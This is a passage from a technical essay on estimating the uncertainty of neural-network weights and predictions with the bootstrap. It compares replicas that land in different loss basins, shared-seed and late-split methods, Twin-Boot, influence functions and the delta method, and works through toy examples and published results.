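A large network has so many basins that two independent replicas will almost never share one, so the bootstrap estimate is reliably too large instead of erratic. Fort and colleagues found that independently trained networks had almost orthogonal weight vectors. If replicas are orthogonal and have length r, the squared distance between any two is 2r², so their total variance is r². A typical weight would then have a standard error about as large as the weight itself, whatever the size of the dataset. The average of B such replicas would have length r/√B, which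 approaches zero as B grows.

### The step that fails

The derivation of the sandwich formula expanded the slope of the reweighted loss around the original fit:

0 ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ gᵢ + H*(ŵ* − ŵ)

Suppose the original fit is 1 and a resample has an average of 1.05. The reweighted slope at the original fit is −0.1 and the second derivative is 2, so the formula predicts a move of 0.05. A refit that stays on the positive side ends at 1.05, as predicted. A refit that starts on the negative side ends at −1.05, a move of −2.05. Substituting that move into the right-hand side gives −0.1 + 2 × (−2.05) = −4.2, which is far from zero.

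Both refits are true minima of the reweighted loss, with curvature 2 at each. The gradients have finite variance, and the resample is ordinary. The expansion fails only because the difference between the replica and the original fit is no longer small. More data cannot make it small, because the second refit would still be about 2 away from the first.

Theorems about bootstrapping parameters rule this out by assuming a unique optimum, as *Multiplier U-processes* (2021) does. *A variational framework for modal estimation* (2026) makes a similar assumption for its basic theorem, but also has a version for several locally separated optima, in which the analyst first matches the optima found in each replica to those of the original fit. In the example, this would mean comparing positive fits with positive fits. A network replica, however, gives only one of an astronomical number of minima, and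 the original fit may contain nothing to match it to.

The corresponding step can still work for the fitted function. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) proves a bootstrap theorem for the predictions of fully retrained networks, and part of the proof shows that the replica's function stays close to the original one. In the example, both refits predict 1.05, which is close to the original prediction of 1. The proof defines the replica as the exact minimiser of the squared error, which ordinary training is not guaranteed to find.

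### Does fixing the seed help?

The obvious remedy is to give every replica the same starting weights and batch order, so that only the data differ. The law of total variance shows why this is attractive. The earlier split first averaged each weight over seeds and then took the variance of that average over datasets. In the example the average over seeds is 0 for every dataset, so the data term is 0 and the seed term is the full 1.0025. An expensive design with many seeds per resample would therefore conclude that the data have no effect on w. Reversing the order gives

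Var(w) = E_s[ Var_D(w | s) ] + Var_s( E_D[w | s] )

Here the first term is 0.0025, which is the local variance, and the second is 1. Holding the seed fixed gives the right answer because each starting sign always leads to the same basin.

That may not be true when the boundary between basins moves with the data. Suppose a run starts 0.02 from a boundary whose position has a standard deviation of 0.05 across resamples. About 34% of replicas then start on the wrong side, even though they all have the same seed. With a hundred times as much data, the standard deviation falls to 0.005, and only about one replica in 32,000 starts on the wrong side. In a simple landscape, fixing the seed and collecting more data should therefore keep replicas in the same basin for nearly all starting points.

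Networks are much more sensitive than this. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen time, copied it, slightly perturbed one copy and finished training both. They kept every other source of randomness identical, including the batches, the random alterations to the data and the hardware rounding. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led to a loss barrier between the finished copies, but the same change later did not. Wider or shallower networks and a more gradual initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but did not remove the early sensitivity.

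Resampling disturbs training far more than this. To preserve the batch order, an analyst can leave each observation in its place and multiply its loss by its bootstrap count vᵢ. In a batch of b observations, this changes the gradient by

(1/b) Σᵢ (vᵢ − 1) gᵢ

The counts have a variance of about 1, so the covariance of this change is about 1/b times the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. That is at least as large as the ordinary noise from choosing a batch at random, and it does not depend on n. Resampling therefore disturbs each step of a replica with a fixed seed about as much as reshuffling the batches would. Frankle and colleagues found that reshuffling, together with new random alterations to the images, was enough to put high barriers between copies of their larger networks. If each step used the whole dataset, the disturbance would shrink as 1/√n, but Kwok and colleagues found that even a tiny disturbance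 early in training was enough to create barriers.

*Asymptotics of the Empirical Bootstrap Method Beyond Asymptotic Normality* (2020) adds a theoretical reason to worry by proving that the bootstrap is inconsistent for estimators that are sensitive to small uniform perturbations. The theorem is not specifically about networks, and Kwok and colleagues perturbed weights instead of data. No published study appears to have tested the question directly by training bootstrap replicas with the same seed and measuring the barriers between them. The existing evidence suggests that a fixed seed will not keep the replicas of a large network in one basin if they train from scratch.

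A fixed start is more likely to keep the replicas in one basin during fine-tuning, where they all begin from the same pre-trained network. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although stability varied greatly between tasks, and in some cases more pre-training made language models less stable. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found separate basins even in fine-tuning. It compared text classifiers that all started from the language model BERT and differed only in the data order and the starting weights of the final layer. On each of three tasks, the classifiers formed clusters, with higher barriers between clusters than within them, where barriers were low.

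### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have measured the two terms of the basin decomposition for bootstrap replicas of a deep network. The closest measurements come from Bayesian neural networks, where a sampler moves through parameter space and visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. If every independent run of the sampler, called a chain, stayed in one basin, the variance within chains and the variance between chains would correspond to the two terms.

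*Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) measured both variances layer by layer in seven-layer networks fitted to small regression datasets. In the first layer, chains concentrated on separate modes. In deeper layers, the weights varied much more within each chain and the modes were better connected, but the variance fell again in the last layer. Sommer and colleagues suggest that neurons in the middle of a network can swap roles more easily than those closely tied to the inputs or outputs. If bootstrap replicas behave similarly, the inter-basin share of the variance will differ greatly between layers, and a single figure for the whole network will hide this.

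In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran three chains for a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, using 512 specialised processors. For each weight, they divided the variance pooled over all chains by the average variance within a chain. This ratio would be 401 in the two-minimum example with 1,000 observations. In their network, it was small for most weights but very large for some. The same ratio for the predicted probabilities on test images was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases.

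These results do not show that most weights vary little between basins, because a single chain can cover several basins by the straight-line test. In a two-dimensional slice through parameter space, samples from one chain fell in three seemingly separate regions of high probability. Izmailov and colleagues also argue that in large networks the prior tends to set the scale of the posterior. A small ratio can therefore mean that the prior lets each chain move a long way.

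For ordinary training, researchers have measured distances but have not split them by basin. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) removed the known symmetries from a small network's trained weights and compared 1,000,000 random pairs. No two sets of weights were closer than about 4, and typical distances were 6 to 8. All the trained sets were about 10 from a hand-built set that reached the global minimum, so the distances between these runs would have understated how far each was from the best solution.

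By contrast, *Understanding Weight Similarity of Neural Networks via Chain Normalization Rule and Hypothesis-Training-Testing* (2022) reports that repeated runs of the same network reach similar solutions after the weights are normalised by the paper's own method. The two findings are hard to compare because similarity between normalised weights does not measure the variance of the original weights.

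Even the within-basin term may not cleanly measure local uncertainty. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained networks with 819,557 parameters on MNIST. All of them reached zero training error by epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but their weights kept moving through a flat region of the loss until training ended at epoch 200. The final position therefore depends partly on when training stops. Networks that started from the same weights but saw the data in different orders ended far apart, at roughly equal distances from one another, even when they shared their first ten epochs. They all trained on the same data, so none of that distance was sampling variance. Lipton did not measure the loss barriers between these networks, so some or all of them may have been in the same basin.

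### The training procedure as the estimator

All of this assumes that the analyst wants to know how far one minimum moves. One can also reasonably treat the whole randomised training procedure, including the choice of seed, as the estimator. Sluijterman and colleagues treat a network this way, as a random predictor with one error from the data and another from the optimisation.

On this view, the bootstrap is correct in the two-minimum example. If someone repeatedly collected 1,000 new observations and trained with a new random sign each time, w would have a standard deviation of about 1.001, as it does across the replicas. The law of total variance splits the variance of w into two terms, but it does not imply that either term is an error.

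The same view explains why replicas should have new seeds. In *Comment on "An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation"*, Shyamsundar (2025) critiques a method used by the ATLAS particle-physics experiment at CERN and stresses that each bootstrap repetition must follow the original analysis exactly. An analyst who used a random seed for the original fit should therefore use a new random seed for each replica. Reusing the original seed measures only how the result for that seed depends on the data.

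The variation between basins can also have practical consequences. In one task Juneja and colleagues studied, classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers in one cluster largely ignored word order, so they could treat "the dog scared the cat" and "the dog was scared by the cat" as equivalent, while those in the other cluster were more sensitive to syntax. Someone who plans to fine-tune such a model once and then use it needs to know that either kind can result, which an estimate of local uncertainty would not show.

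The analyst must also specify whether the procedure's output is one network or an average of several. ATLAS trained many networks on resampled data and averaged their outputs. It then estimated the uncertainty of the average by drawing repeatedly from the trained networks. Shyamsundar tested the logic of this on a simpler problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution. The final estimate averages M fits, each made to a resample of the same N observations and each with some added training noise. If single observations have variance σ² and the training noise has variance δ², the variance of the final estimate is approximately

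σ²/N + σ²/(NM) + δ²/M

The three terms come from the original data, the resampling and the training noise, in that order. Training more networks reduces only the last two. ATLAS's method estimates those two but omits the first. With a million observations, 1,000 fits and σ = 100, the true standard deviation was 0.1, but the method gave 0.0032. Shyamsundar expects little effect on ATLAS's published measurement, because the omitted source was a small part of its total uncertainty.

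For a single fit to the original data, the variance in this problem would be σ²/N + δ², which includes all of the training noise. The right variance therefore depends on what the analyst plans to report. Averaging outputs is often sensible, but averaging weights across basins is not. In the two-minimum example, the average weight over all seeds is 0 for every dataset, so it has zero variance but is useless as an estimate.

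### What the data leave undetermined

The spread of the replicas can depend on how the runs are initialized, so it doesn't reliably measure how much the data leave undetermined, even if we treat the procedure as the estimator. In the example, the standard deviation of the replicas is 1.001 when half the runs start with a positive sign, 0.60 when 90% do, and 0.05 when all do. The data and the loss are the same in each case, and both signs fit equally well.

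The choice of starting weights also affects real networks. *The distance between the weights of the neural network is meaningful* (2021) trained each of seven networks 1,000 times and found that every trained network was closer to its own starting weights than to those of any other run. In *New Algorithm to Investigate Neural Networks*, twenty minima of a small network were fairly close to the points where the final minimisation began, while the distances between the minima were close to those between random vectors. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), three runs started far apart in parameter space and moved even further apart during training. The spread of trained weights is therefore partly the spread of the starting weights, which the analyst chose.

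Independent training can also miss many solutions that the data allow. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) looked for alternatives by starting from one trained network and moving its weights in directions that barely changed its outputs. After each move, the researchers trained the network briefly to restore the original outputs. They could also steer the search towards networks with different internal activity. On a task that required remembering three binary values, they compared networks from these searches with ten independently trained ones. All of them were over 99.9% accurate, but the steered searches found internal representations much further from the original than independent training did. Some of the alternatives became less reliable when the researchers disturbed their internal states or lengthened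 the memory period, a weakness that did not show up on the ordinary task.

The two quantities can agree in the special case that Rügamer identified, where the network has one hidden layer and no surplus neurons, and the data are unlimited. Even then, they agree only if training reaches every ordering of the neurons equally often.

In the two-minimum example, the possible questions have quite different answers:

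| Question | What to report | 1,000 observations | 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far would this minimum move with new data? | Local uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| How much would w vary if someone repeated the whole procedure? | Standard deviation over new data and new seeds | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Which values of w are compatible with the data? | A range around each minimum | −1 ± 0.1 and 1 ± 0.1 | −1 ± 0.01 and 1 ± 0.01 |

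Someone who wants to add noise to the weights during training without pushing them out of their basin needs the first answer. A team that wants to know whether others could reproduce its weights needs the second. The third matters most when the parameter has a physical meaning. If two minima give different speeds for sound waves underground, both may be real possibilities, and reporting only the local uncertainty around one would make the result look far too certain. A standard deviation that combines them would not help much either, because the geologist could not recover the two speeds from it.

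## Can the replicas be kept near one minimum?

To estimate local uncertainty, an analyst has to keep the replicas in the same basin. Giving them the same seed probably won't do this for a large network trained from scratch, but starting them from a shared point later in training might. Frankle and colleagues found that copies of an image network ended with no barrier between them, at least on test images, if they had shared the first 1.5% to 20% of training. A bootstrap could therefore train one network most of the way and switch to each replica's own data only at the end. The replicas' neurons would also start in the same order, so the analyst wouldn't have to match them afterwards.

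### Repeating the end of training

Sluijterman and colleagues turn this idea into a method for regression, which they call Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles. Each network has two outputs for an input x: a prediction f̂ᵢ(x) and an estimate σ̂ᵢ²(x) of the noise variance there. The method has four steps:

1. Train M networks on the same data with different seeds. Save the state of each network and its optimiser when a fraction r of the epochs remains.
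2. Finish training, which gives the predictions f̂ᵢ.
3. For every training input, simulate a new output from a normal distribution with mean f̂ᵢ(x) and variance σ̂ᵢ²(x).
4. Return to the saved state and repeat the remaining epochs on the new outputs, which gives a retrained network with predictions f̃ᵢ.

This is a parametric bootstrap with one replica per network. Sluijterman and colleagues use five networks and repeat the last 30% of training for each, so the procedure takes as much compute as 6.5 training runs. The ensemble still predicts with the average of the five original networks, f̄(x), so its accuracy doesn't change.

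The method assumes that each network's error at x is the sum of a part from the data, which all M networks share, and an independent part from the seed. The variance of the average is then

Var(f̄) = σ²_data + σ²_seed/M

Training more networks on the same data reduces only the seed term. The two estimates are

σ̂²_data = (1/M) Σᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

σ̂²_seed = (1/(M − 1)) Σᵢ (f̂ᵢ − f̄)²

The confidence interval is f̄ ± t √(σ̂²_data + σ̂²_seed/M), where t comes from Student's t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. Sluijterman and colleagues prove that this interval covers the true function at least at its nominal rate if the errors are normal and unbiased and the retrained networks scatter around the originals with variance σ²_data.

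### How often the intervals cover the truth

Testing a confidence interval requires knowing the true function, so Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to each of eight standard regression datasets and treated the forest as the true function. A second forest supplied the noise variance. They simulated 100 datasets from each pair of forests and trained small networks on them. For every test input, they counted how often an 80% interval contained the true value. The score in this table is the average squared difference between that frequency and 0.8, in units of 10⁻², so lower is better.

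| Simulated dataset | Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles | Ordinary deep ensemble | Naive bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 7.8 | 11 | 18 |
| Concrete | 2.6 | 8.2 | 33 |
| Energy | 4.0 | 6.7 | 37 |
| Kin8nm | 0.78 | 0.63 | 62 |
| Naval | 2.1 | 3.6 | 59 |
| Power | 8.5 | 12 | 33 |
| Yacht | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| Wine | 0.89 | 2.6 | 8.6 |

On the Concrete dataset, these scores correspond to typical coverage errors of 16, 29 and 57 percentage points. The new method beat ordinary ensembles on seven of the eight datasets. A method based on dropout matched or beat it on Boston, Energy and Yacht, but did far worse on the other five.

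Intervals that always contained the truth would score 4, so a higher score means that the intervals miss the truth too often at some inputs. The new method has this problem on Boston, Power and Yacht. Sluijterman and colleagues followed one network through all 100 Boston simulations and found a large systematic error at some inputs, which no estimate of variance can correct. How much the new method improves on ordinary ensembles also depends on the simulated truth. When a neural network generated the data, which made the task easier, the scores for 90% intervals on Concrete were 2.4 for the new method and 3.3 for ordinary ensembles. In a similar test where forests generated the data, the scores were 4.1 and 8.6.

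The naive bootstrap, which trains every network on its own resample, had the worst score of the three methods in the table on every dataset. Its score of 62 on Kin8nm is close to 64, the score for intervals that never contain the truth. Inter-basin distance would make the intervals wider, so it can't explain this. The predictions had a root mean squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary ensemble, but the average interval extended only 0.06 either side of its centre. Sluijterman and colleagues attribute the larger error to the smaller number of distinct observations in a resample. That alone seems unlikely to make almost every interval miss, so part of the gap may come from the way they set up the naive bootstrap.

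### Checking the two variances

For four of the datasets, Sluijterman and colleagues also checked the variance estimates. They trained 50 networks on one simulated dataset and repeated the end of training for each. They then trained another 50 networks, each with its own newly simulated outputs. The variance across this second group comes from both the data and the seed, so it should equal the sum of the estimates for each source.

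| Simulated dataset | Estimated data variance | Estimated seed variance | Sum of estimates | Variance with new outputs and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.91 | 1.52 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| Concrete | 6.02 | 6.45 | 12.47 | 13.03 |
| Energy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Kin8nm | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 | 0.0027 |

The sum is within 5% of the last column on three datasets and 22% too high on Kin8nm. The data variance is the harder part to estimate. Its correct value is the last column minus the seed variance, which is 0.0010 for Kin8nm, so the method's estimate there is 60% too high. On the other three datasets the estimate is within 10%.

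These figures also help explain the results for ordinary ensembles. Sluijterman and colleagues compute an ensemble's interval from the spread between its members, which measures only the seed variance. With five networks, this gives an average variance of about 1.22 on Boston, while the variance of the ensemble's prediction is 0.91 + 1.52/5 = 1.21. The two nearly match by accident. On Concrete they are 5.2 and 7.3, so the intervals there are too narrow.

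How much of the variance in the predictions comes from the data, rather than the seed, depends on the size of the dataset. Using a large dataset on protein structure, Sluijterman and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same simulated outputs and 50 on different ones, at a range of training-set sizes. Most of the variance came from the data when there were fewer than about 5,000 training points, and the data's share was still significant in larger training sets. The data variance shrank roughly as 1/√n, whereas the sandwich formula predicts 1/n. At that rate, a hundred times as much data would reduce the variance by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Sluijterman and colleagues leave the reason open.

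### Too little time to move

All of these tests concern predictions. For each weight, averaging the squared differences between the retrained and original networks in the same pairs would also estimate the average variance within basins. Sluijterman and colleagues did not compute this variance, and they did not measure the loss barriers between the networks in a pair. The pairs probably do share basins, because they split after 70% of training, much later than Frankle and colleagues needed.

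A late split has a drawback, though. Suppose the new outputs move the minimum by a distance Δ in a direction with curvature h. Each step of gradient descent with step size η closes a fraction ηh of the remaining gap, so after k steps the retrained network has moved away from the original by

[1 − (1 − ηh)^k] Δ

The distance the network moves soon reaches Δ in a sharply curved direction, but is only about ηhkΔ in a nearly flat one. If the network moves a tenth of Δ, the variance estimate is 1% of what it should be. Minima move furthest in flat directions, so the method underestimates the variance most where the uncertainty is greatest.

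When Sluijterman and colleagues repeated 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of training, the average width of an 80% interval was 2.84, 3.16, 3.4 and 3.7 respectively. Coverage improved with each increase, with no sign of levelling off. Repeating all of training, however, would let the replicas end in different basins again. Sluijterman and colleagues recommend repeating 20% to 40%, which worked well across their datasets, but the width of the interval depends partly on the fraction chosen.

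The method also needs a good estimate of the noise, so it fails in the same way as the residual bootstrap when a network has memorised its training outputs. Classification networks do not give separate estimates of the mean and the noise, so the method does not apply to them.

### Two networks that train together

Twin-Boot, the method that Brito proposes, varies the data from the beginning of training and keeps pulling two replicas back together:

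1. Start two networks, the twins, with the same weights, and draw one resample of the data for each.
2. At every step, add random noise to each twin's weights, compute the gradient on a batch from its own resample, and update the weights.
3. For a layer with D weights, estimate the variance per weight as s² = ‖w₁ − w₂‖²/(2D), where w₁ and w₂ are the twins' weights in that layer. This estimate also sets the size of the noise in step 2.
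4. At scheduled epochs, reset the twins. Replace both with independent draws from a normal distribution centred on their average, with variance s² for each weight.

After training, the average of the twins' weights serves as the final network. The whole procedure costs about twice as much as ordinary training.

The estimate in step 3 works because the mean squared distance between two independent replicas is twice their variance. For a single weight, one pair of replicas gives the variance with a relative error of √2, or 141%. Under Brito's assumptions, pooling the D weights in a layer reduces this error to √(2/D), or 0.14% for a million weights.

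Brito tested the resets on a landscape with two parameters and two wells 2 units apart. Without resets, the twins ended in different wells. Brito also trained the twins under a range of settings for 40 epochs, with resets after epochs 1, 2, 6 and 12. The final s agreed with a prediction from the curvature of a single well. It grew with the noise in the data, shrank as 1/√n, and hardly changed with the learning rate or batch size. Twin-Boot can therefore measure local uncertainty in a simple landscape when the twins train for 28 epochs after the last reset.

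### What a reset does to the estimate

A reset gives the twins a common centre but doesn't bring them closer together. Their new weight vectors are independent draws with variance s² per weight, so the expected squared distance between them is 2Ds², the same as before the reset. Any error in the old estimate therefore remains, including any error caused by the distance between basins.

Suppose the twins have already settled in the two wells. Their squared distance is 4 and D is 2, so s is 1. A reset centres them on the ridge between the wells and puts each twin on a random side, so half the time they are on opposite sides again. In a layer with many weights, a reset spreads the same distance over all directions, so both twins land near the midpoint between their old positions, where the loss may be high. Resets therefore have to start before the twins separate, and Brito schedules frequent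 resets early in training.

Only further training can correct the old estimate. Let ρ = (1 − ηh)^k be the fraction of a gap that remains after k steps, and let τ² be the correct variance in that direction. Just before the next reset, the expected estimate is

(1 − ρ)²τ² + ρ²s²

If the analyst estimates each direction separately, repeated resets bring this to τ²(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). That is 82% of the correct value if training between resets closes 90% of the gap, 33% if it closes half, and 5% if it closes a tenth. With Brito's layer-wide estimate, each reset also adds the layer's average noise to completely flat directions, where training never removes it. The twins then appear to have a definite variance in directions that the data don't determine at all.

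Resets also make the twins correlated. If the twins are independent with variance τ² before a reset, their average has variance τ²/2. Redrawing each twin separately around that average adds variance τ², so each has a total variance of 3τ²/2 and their correlation is 1/3. Brito uses separate draws to stop information passing between the twins' resamples, but the noise only hides the shared centre, which still depends on both resamples. The correlation does not bias the estimate immediately, because the shared part cancels when one twin is subtracted from the other. However, until enough training has passed, the twins are not independent draws from the bootstrap distribution, which the variance argument requires.

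### One number for a million weights

The claimed error of 0.14% assumes that all the weights in a layer vary independently and by the same amount. If they have covariance matrix Σ, the relative error of s² for independent, normally distributed twins is √(2/D_eff), where

D_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. D_eff equals D only if the variance is the same in every direction. Suppose that, in a layer with a million weights, one direction has a million times the variance of each of the others. Then D_eff is about 4, and the relative error is 71%. The sandwich formula gives nearly flat directions very large variances, so a few directions could well dominate. The estimate may look stable during training even if it is wrong, because the twins keep the same two resamples throughout. It also gives every weight in a layer the same standard error.

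The twins also differ because they train on different batches. For plain gradient descent with batches of b examples, this adds a variance of roughly ηhn/(2b) times the sampling variance, where η is the learning rate, h is the curvature of the loss and n is the number of training examples. In Brito's simplest test, which estimates the centre of 400 points with batches of 200, the ratio is about 0.1. With 50,000 images and batches of 64, it is 390ηh, so the batch noise exceeds the sampling variance unless ηh is below about 0.0026. This is only a rough guide for Brito's image network, which was trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales the steps for each weight separately. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, as in the two-well tests, reduces the batch noise.

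### Results on images and seismic data

Brito trained VGG-16, an image network, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with a reset after every epoch. In the plots, the gap between training and validation accuracy is smaller than for a baseline without injected noise, and the predicted probabilities are closer to the actual frequencies. The estimated s fell quickly at first and then settled into a stable pattern, with the final layer among the most uncertain. These results suggest that the noise works as a regulariser. They don't show that estimating the noise size from the twins helps, because there was no comparison with fixed noise of a similar size.

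In the seismic problem, the task is to reconstruct a 30 × 30 map of wave speeds from 4,096 simulated measurements. Brito compared Twin-Boot with a standard optimiser over 25 seeds:

| | Training loss | Test loss | Reconstruction error | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-Boot | 0.0007 | 0.0032 | 0.0098 | 8.5 |
| Standard optimiser | 0.0002 | 0.0315 | 0.0338 | 6.0 |

Twin-Boot's test loss is about a tenth of the standard optimiser's, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart. The standard optimiser had clearly overfitted. Brito estimated s for each patch of 3 × 3 cells, and s was highest roughly where the reconstruction was worst. An analyst could use a map of s to decide where to measure next. But a patch has only nine parameters, so even under Brito's assumptions each s² has a relative error of 47%. Even if the map ranks the patches correctly, its standard errors could be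 the wrong size.

Brito did not compare the twins with a many-replica bootstrap in any deep-network run, so the claim that s² measures local uncertainty in such networks is untested. A test on CIFAR-10 would be feasible: someone could train one network most of the way, finish training 50 copies on different resamples, and compare the variance across the copies in each layer with s². The injected noise changes the loss that Twin-Boot minimises, so the copies would need the same noise for a fair comparison.

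### One linear step from a single fit

The derivation of the sandwich formula suggests a way to avoid refitting. Given the resampling weights vᵢ, the infinitesimal jackknife approximates each replica by ŵ − H⁻¹(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢgᵢ. This method needs only one trained model, and it describes only the minimum that the model has reached. According to the related influence function, removing observation i moves the fit by about H⁻¹gᵢ/n. Summing the outer products of these movements over all observations gives the sandwich covariance, H⁻¹SH⁻¹/n.

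For the five numbers 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9, H is 2 and the gradient for the 9 is −8. The formula predicts that removing the 9 changes the average by −8/(2 × 5) = −0.8. The real change is −1, from 5 to 4.

Giordano, Stephenson and Liu (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, give explicit bounds on the error of the linear step for finite datasets, and find that this step can be ten times faster than refitting. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) applies the method to deep networks to generate any number of approximate bootstrap replicas from a single fit. But the linear step requires the fit to be at a minimum and the Hessian to be invertible, and deep networks often meet neither condition.

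#### Damping

The usual remedy for a Hessian with no inverse is to replace H by H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Practitioners call this damping. In a direction with curvature h, it multiplies the sandwich variance by

(h/(h + λ))²

The variance falls to a quarter of its undamped value if h equals λ, and to under 1% if h is a tenth of λ.

The gradients gᵢ have no component in a direction that leaves the function unchanged, so the damped sandwich formula gives a variance of zero there. The shorter formula, H⁻¹/n, gives 1/(λn) after damping, which depends only on the analyst's choice of λ and the number of observations. Neither variance reflects what the data determine. Even the toy network in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) had zero and near-zero eigenvalues, and the paper calculated influence with several values of λ.

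Damping is easier to justify when the training loss includes weight decay, because that penalty adds the same curvature in every direction. The damped formula describes the variance of the penalised fit, but not the bias the penalty introduces.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling weights near the trained network. The method scales to networks with billions of parameters and agrees with classical influence functions in large samples when the Hessian is invertible. Sampling removes the numerical problem, but in flat directions the result must still depend on how far the sampler can move.

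#### Unfinished training and perfect fits

If training stops before reaching a minimum, the linear step can be too long. In a direction with curvature h, refits that also stopped after k steps of gradient descent with learning rate η would move only the fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^k of the distance to the new minimum. In a flat direction, damping by λ has about the same effect as stopping after 1/(ηλ) steps, so setting λ to about 1/(ηk) might imitate early stopping.

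A perfect fit causes the opposite problem. If a network trained with squared error reproduces every training output exactly, every gᵢ is zero, and so is the sandwich variance. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) uses a version of the jackknife that divides each residual by one minus the observation's leverage, a measure of how strongly its output affects the prediction at its own input. In the five-number example, the leverage is 1/5, and dividing −0.8 by 1 − 1/5 gives the exact change of −1. Near a perfect fit, the residual and the divisor can both be small while their ratio is not.

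Nodet and George checked their estimate of the prediction variance on a one-input regression problem by training networks on 100 fresh datasets. It closely matched the true variance, including where the noise varied and where there were few observations. A simpler estimate, which assumed constant noise and fixed inputs, was too small where there were few observations. On CIFAR-10, they measured how often a misclassified image received a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one. For a ResNet, this happened 86% of the time with their estimate and 88% with an ensemble of ten networks. For another type of network, the figures were 75% and 80%. Their method took minutes, while the ensemble took hours. The CIFAR-10 test checks only the ranking of the uncertainties, and they say the quality of the linear approximation needs more study.

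### Do influence functions predict retraining?

Most tests of influence functions compare their predictions with the effect of removing an example and retraining. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) summarises a long dispute about the results. Basu and colleagues found that the predictions could disagree with retraining and were sensitive to a network's depth and regularisation. Epifano and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the tests' design, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues attributed much of it to the randomness of training.

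Bae and colleagues identified three main causes, which *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes as damping, unconverged training and the effect of the starting weights. They concluded that influence functions approximate a different experiment, which starts from the trained network, raises the loss on the removed example, and penalises large changes in the weights and predictions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also identifies the assumption that retraining starts from the final weights as a large source of error.

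Influence functions start from the final weights, which is an advantage for estimating local uncertainty. A network retrained from scratch can end in another basin, but an estimate of the local shift doesn't need to predict that, so some of the evidence against influence functions doesn't apply here. Damping and unconverged training are still problems because they change the size of the local shift.

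Many uses of influence functions only require ranking the effects correctly, but a standard error also requires the right magnitudes. According to *Better Hessians Matter*, the predicted effects of removing groups of examples can have a high rank correlation with the real effects but large absolute errors. This is a concern for the bootstrap because a typical resample leaves out more than a third of the observations.

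The largest controlled test so far also concerns ranking. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For another, the figure was only 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it was at most 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. The scores used gradients rescaled to the same length, so they don't measure how far the weights would move.

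### The delta method against real replicas

*A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning Classification* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2021) tests the linear approximation more directly, against actual bootstrap replicas of two small image networks, with 93,322 parameters for MNIST and 122,570 for CIFAR-10. The delta method is the formula given earlier for the variance of a prediction, ∇f(x)ᵀ Σ ∇f(x). Nilsen and colleagues estimated Σ from the gradients at one trained network, with damping equal to the weight decay, and compared the delta method's results with the spread of predictions across 100 replicas.

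The standard deviations from the two methods were strongly correlated, with an R² of 0.94 on MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. But the delta method's values were too high on MNIST and too low on CIFAR-10, so no single correction would fix both. The high correlation is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because both methods give small standard deviations to classes that the network confidently rules out.

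Nilsen and colleagues trained one set of replicas with different starting weights and another with the same starting weights. They didn't shuffle the data and their software was deterministic, so the replicas in the second set differed only in their resamples. The second set's predictions varied less, and on CIFAR-10 the standard deviation of its final training loss was less than half that of the first set. They suggest that different starting weights lead to different minima, and that the delta method misses this part of the variance. That would make the replicas with a common start the better standard for local uncertainty, but the delta method correlated slightly better with the replicas that had different starts. They didn't measure barriers, so even the replicas with a common start may have ended in several basins.

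The delta method was 4.6 times faster than 50 replicas on MNIST and 5.9 times faster on CIFAR-10, where it took 1 hour 19 minutes instead of 7 hours 38 minutes. The speedup is useful, but the method still takes as long as several training runs. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) groups the delta method, influence functions and the infinitesimal jackknife into one family, and allows the analyst to learn the covariance matrix. According to the paper, the delta method needs strong assumptions in neural networks.

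### Very wide networks

The linear approximation is most accurate for extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. Huang and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the infinitesimal jackknife gives a consistent estimate of the variance of predictions. But computing it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, which they advise against for large datasets.

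They found a simple way to remove the effect of the starting weights instead. Let s(x) be the output of the untrained network, s(X) its outputs on the training inputs, and y the training outputs. For a suitable row vector A(x), the trained network computes

s(x) + A(x)(y − s(X))

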